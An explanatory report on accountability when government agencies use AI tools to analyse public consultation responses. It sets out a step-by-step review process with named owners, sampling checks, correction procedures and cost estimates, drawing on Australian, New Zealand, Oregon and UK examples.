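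Some uses of AI in report writing may not need an owner. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, the policy covers systems designed to use personal data and uses that will materially influence administrative decisions, among others, but not incidental or lower-risk uses. A tool that sorts patients' named complaints would probably be in scope. An official who asks Copilot to suggest headings for 200 anonymous comments might be outside it. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to work out which existing uses are in scope and apply the policy to them, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*.

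An agency can also treat a general product such as Copilot as a single use with one owner. That person could explain why the agency uses Copilot, but probably not why a particular report put one theme first. Agencies may split ownership between business and technology staff, which makes sense because policy staff know the subject and engineers know the tool. But a theme list depends on both kinds of knowledge, so each group could assume the other had checked it.

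The agency's guidance on *Accountability* comes closer to addressing individual judgements. It advises agencies to consider what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning when a decision requires discretion.

New Zealand relies more on advice. The government's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025) recommends that each agency choose a senior official, such as its chief digital officer, to guide its use of AI. Decision-makers should have the authority and skills to make informed choices. The *Public Service AI Framework* encourages agencies to follow its principles but is not binding.

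In the Digital.govt.nz scenario, a colleague reviews a summary before publication. That colleague is the only one of these people with a duty tied to a particular document. A department could combine all three approaches, with an owner for the tool, a reviewer for the text and a willing signer, and still have nobody responsible for choosing the themes.

### A worked example with 10,000 responses

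In this illustrative process, the health department asks the public one open question, "How could we improve family doctors' services?", and receives 10,000 short answers. It uses a tool to propose 40 themes, sort the answers and draft a summary. The finished report will contain eight conclusions and 30 references.

Long submissions from organisations do not go through the tool. Policy experts read them individually, as they did at the Independent Water Commission. The Commission merged campaign answers with other responses only where the campaign had asked an equivalent question, and the health department could use the same rule.

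The department records each owner's name and gives their role in the published report. Owners may delegate the work, but they must be able to explain the judgement and have the authority to delay the report. Someone other than the owner checks the work.

| Step | Choice | Owner | Check | Record | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question put to the tool | What the question means and what background the model receives | Head of policy | A colleague compares the tool's version of the question with the original | Both versions, prompt, settings and model version | The tool's version narrows the question |
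| Theme list | Which complaints to count together | Lead analyst | Two analysts each read 200 random answers before seeing the list, then examine every merger | Original and merged themes, with reasons for changes | A heading combines problems that need different solutions |
| Mapping | Which themes fit each answer | Lead analyst | Two analysts label the same 300 random answers without seeing the tool's labels | All three sets of labels | The tool's count for a leading theme differs from the analysts' by more than a fifth |
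| Summary | What to include and how to word it | Report author | A second reader lists the points in 2,000 random answers, then reads the draft | The list, the tool's draft and all edits | A listed point is missing and nobody has recorded why |
| References | Whether each work supports its claim | Report author | Another official opens each work and marks the relevant passage | Copies of the passages | Nobody can find the work, or it does not support the claim |
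| Conclusions | What the evidence justifies | Head of policy | An official from another team traces each conclusion to its evidence | A note of the evidence | The only support is text the tool wrote |
| Respondents' check | Whether the report describes people's views fairly | Consultation manager | 150 respondents read the passage about their theme | Their replies and any changes | Respondents identify a distortion that the records confirm |
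| Sign-off | Whether to publish | Director | The director questions each owner and reads 50 answers | A signed statement of what staff did and did not check | An owner lacked the time or information to do the job |
| Correction | Whether an error changes a finding | Standards officer outside the team | A second official repeats the affected step | A dated public log | An error removes the support for a conclusion |

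"Stop" means the owner pauses the work until somebody fixes the problem. The minister's office has to accept this before the consultation opens. Otherwise, an analyst who finds a bad heading the day before publication will be under pressure to leave it.

The one-fifth limit for mapping is also a judgement. In the Scottish test of Consult, the tool's count for theme A on question 2 was 27% above the reviewers' count, so the limit would have stopped the work. Its count for theme B was 16% below the reviewers' count and would have passed, even though the two errors together changed which theme came first. The limit works only for common themes, because a theme that appears five times in the sample could exceed it by chance.

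At sign-off, the director signs a more specific version of Oregon's statement that includes how much time each owner had. The director could not honestly sign it if the lead analyst had been given only half an hour.

### Asking respondents whether the report is fair

Respondents are better placed than officials to say whether a report has misunderstood them. Consultation Guru's blog post *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes software that the Dutch company Dembrane provides for public meetings. The software transcribes small-group discussions and identifies themes while the participants are still there, so that they can challenge and refine the analysis. The company claims almost 3,000 projects, but the post gives no figures on how often participants correct the software.

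For a written consultation, the health department could send extracts from the draft to three respondents from each of the 40 themes, and to 30 whose answers received no theme. Each person would see the sentence that covers their point, or the list of themes if they had none, and say what is wrong or missing.

Suppose the analysts had missed the merged heading. A third of the 900 people under "difficulty getting an appointment" had complained about the booking form. If the department picked three of the 900 at random, it would have about a 70% chance, or 1 − (2/3)³, of including at least one person with that complaint. Some people would not reply, so the chance of hearing about the problem would be lower, and the department would need to invite more than 150 people to get 150 replies.

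Respondents can correct the account of what they said, but they cannot tell the department how common their view is. Members of a campaign might also all complain that the report understates their case, so the consultation manager should judge a complaint by whether it identifies a real distortion, not by how many people make it. The check can make the analysis more accurate, but it cannot make an unrepresentative group representative. Consultation Guru points out the same limit for the meeting software.

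### Correcting the published report

The report should give an address for reporting mistakes and the role of the person who will deal with them. That person should not be one of the report's authors, who have a reason to call an error minor.

Suppose a patient writes in after publication to say that the report ignored the booking form. The standards officer uses the records to find the step where the problem began. The original themes show that the tool merged two kinds of complaint and that the lead analyst accepted the merger. A second official then counts each kind separately and finds 600 complaints about appointments and 300 about the form.

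Next, the officer works out what depended on the wrong figure. The report recommended more doctors because 900 people had difficulty getting an appointment, so the head of policy must decide whether 600 complaints still justify the recommendation. The department publishes the old and new figures side by side, with the date and reason for the change. It also tells the minister, who corrects the statement to Parliament. If the same tool and settings produced other reports, their owners need to check them for similar mergers.

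The closest official model is the State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026). It requires agencies to publish a two- to three-page description of each AI use with a public audience. The description must include any appeals or correction paths, how the agency handles incidents, the conditions for rolling the system back, and a dated log of notable changes to the model, data or prompts. These requirements are about correcting an AI system, so a department would have to adapt them for a report, for instance by setting conditions for withdrawing a conclusion instead of rolling back software.

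### What the process costs

In the Scottish test, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check one person's answer to one question. Answers that took them 40 to 60 seconds averaged about 90 words. The estimates below allow a minute to read an answer and two minutes to label it from scratch. They cover checking and correction but not writing the report.

| Step | Basis for the full version | Full (hours) | Reduced (hours) | Minimum (hours) |
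|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Two officials for two hours each | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Theme list | Two samples of 200 answers, then ten minutes per theme | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Mapping | Two analysts label 300 answers each | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Summary | 2,000 answers, then five hours on the draft | 38 | 10 | 0 |
| References | Half an hour for each of 30 works | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Conclusions | An hour for each of eight | 8 | 4 | 3 |
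| Respondents' check | Eight minutes for each of 150 replies | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign-off | Reading and questioning the owners | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Correction | Time held in reserve | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 134 | 60 | 30 |

The full version takes about 18 working days of staff time, spread across several people, and more questions would add to this. If there were six questions, as in the Scottish consultation, and all 10,000 people answered every one, the department would have 60,000 answers and would need separate theme lists and samples for each question.

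With 60 hours, the department gives up the respondents' check, and its second reader sees 500 answers instead of 2,000. The chance that this reader misses a point made by 20 people rises from about 1% to 36%.

With 30 hours, nobody checks the labels or looks for omissions from the summary. The department should then leave out counts and percentages, and tell readers that it has not checked how the tool sorted the answers. It has time to check only 20 references, so it should remove the other ten and any claims that depend on them. It still spends the full 13 hours on the theme list, because a bad list affects every later step. The department also still has to correct mistakes after publication, but the time for this must come from other work.

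### Testing the process on two earlier failures

The theme-list step would probably have caught the gaps in the Scottish theme list. Reviewers there added the label "Other" to 14% of answers. Even if only half of those labels pointed to a missing theme, an analyst who read 200 random answers would have seen about 14 examples. The blind labelling would have given the department a second chance to find the gaps. Showing staff the original themes would not have been enough, because the Scottish staff had the longer list and still approved a list with gaps.

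The references step would have caught the fabricated citations in South Africa's draft AI policy. Checking all 67 references at half an hour each would have taken about 34 hours, in a project that lasted more than a year. The conclusions step would then have shown that the proposals citing "Müller Schmidt" needed other evidence.

Some failures would still get through. If only five of the 10,000 people mention a dangerous fault in the booking form, there is a one-in-three chance that none of them is in the second reader's sample. Their answers might also end up under a theme such as "problems with technology", where they would have little effect on the summary.

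The process is also poor at catching assumptions that everyone in the department shares. If the staff all believe that online booking has been a success, they may describe complaints about it as "resistance to change". Two analysts could agree on that label even if it were unfair. The official from another team or some respondents might object, but this isn't certain. Similarly, naming an owner for each step would not by itself have corrected the confirmation bias at West Midlands Police.

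### Whether the checks cancel the savings

The most practical objection is that these checks use up the time the tool saves, which is the reason for using it. The UK government says Consult could save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, which costs £20 million in staff time, or about £267 a day. At that rate, the full process would cost about £4,800, 20 times the £240 it cost to run the tool for the water review.

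The checks would therefore reduce the advertised savings. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, initial testing suggested that Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. A manual analysis can cost £100,000, and a 400th of that is £250, so the comparison appears to include the cost of running the tool but not of checking it. With the full process, the tool would be about 20 times cheaper than the most expensive manual analysis.

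Some of the 134 hours would be needed even without a tool, since people also write reports with bad references and weak conclusions. The first four steps take 75 hours and replace reading and sorting everything by hand. Labelling all 10,000 answers by hand at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, so the tool still saves around 258 hours.

The objection holds for small consultations. A person could label 2,250 answers, at two minutes each, in 75 hours. A department with fewer answers than that would save little or nothing by using the tool, and would do better to have somebody read them all.

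The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that officials would soon stop reviewing every response individually on some major consultations, but would always review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. The process above is one way to carry out that review.

Savings grow with the number of answers, but so does the risk of missing rare points if the samples stay the same size. With 50,000 answers, a second reader who still read only 2,000 would have a 44% chance of missing a point made by 20 people. To bring this back to about 1%, the reader would have to read 10,000 answers, which would take 167 hours. The first four steps would then take about 209 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for labelling every answer by hand.
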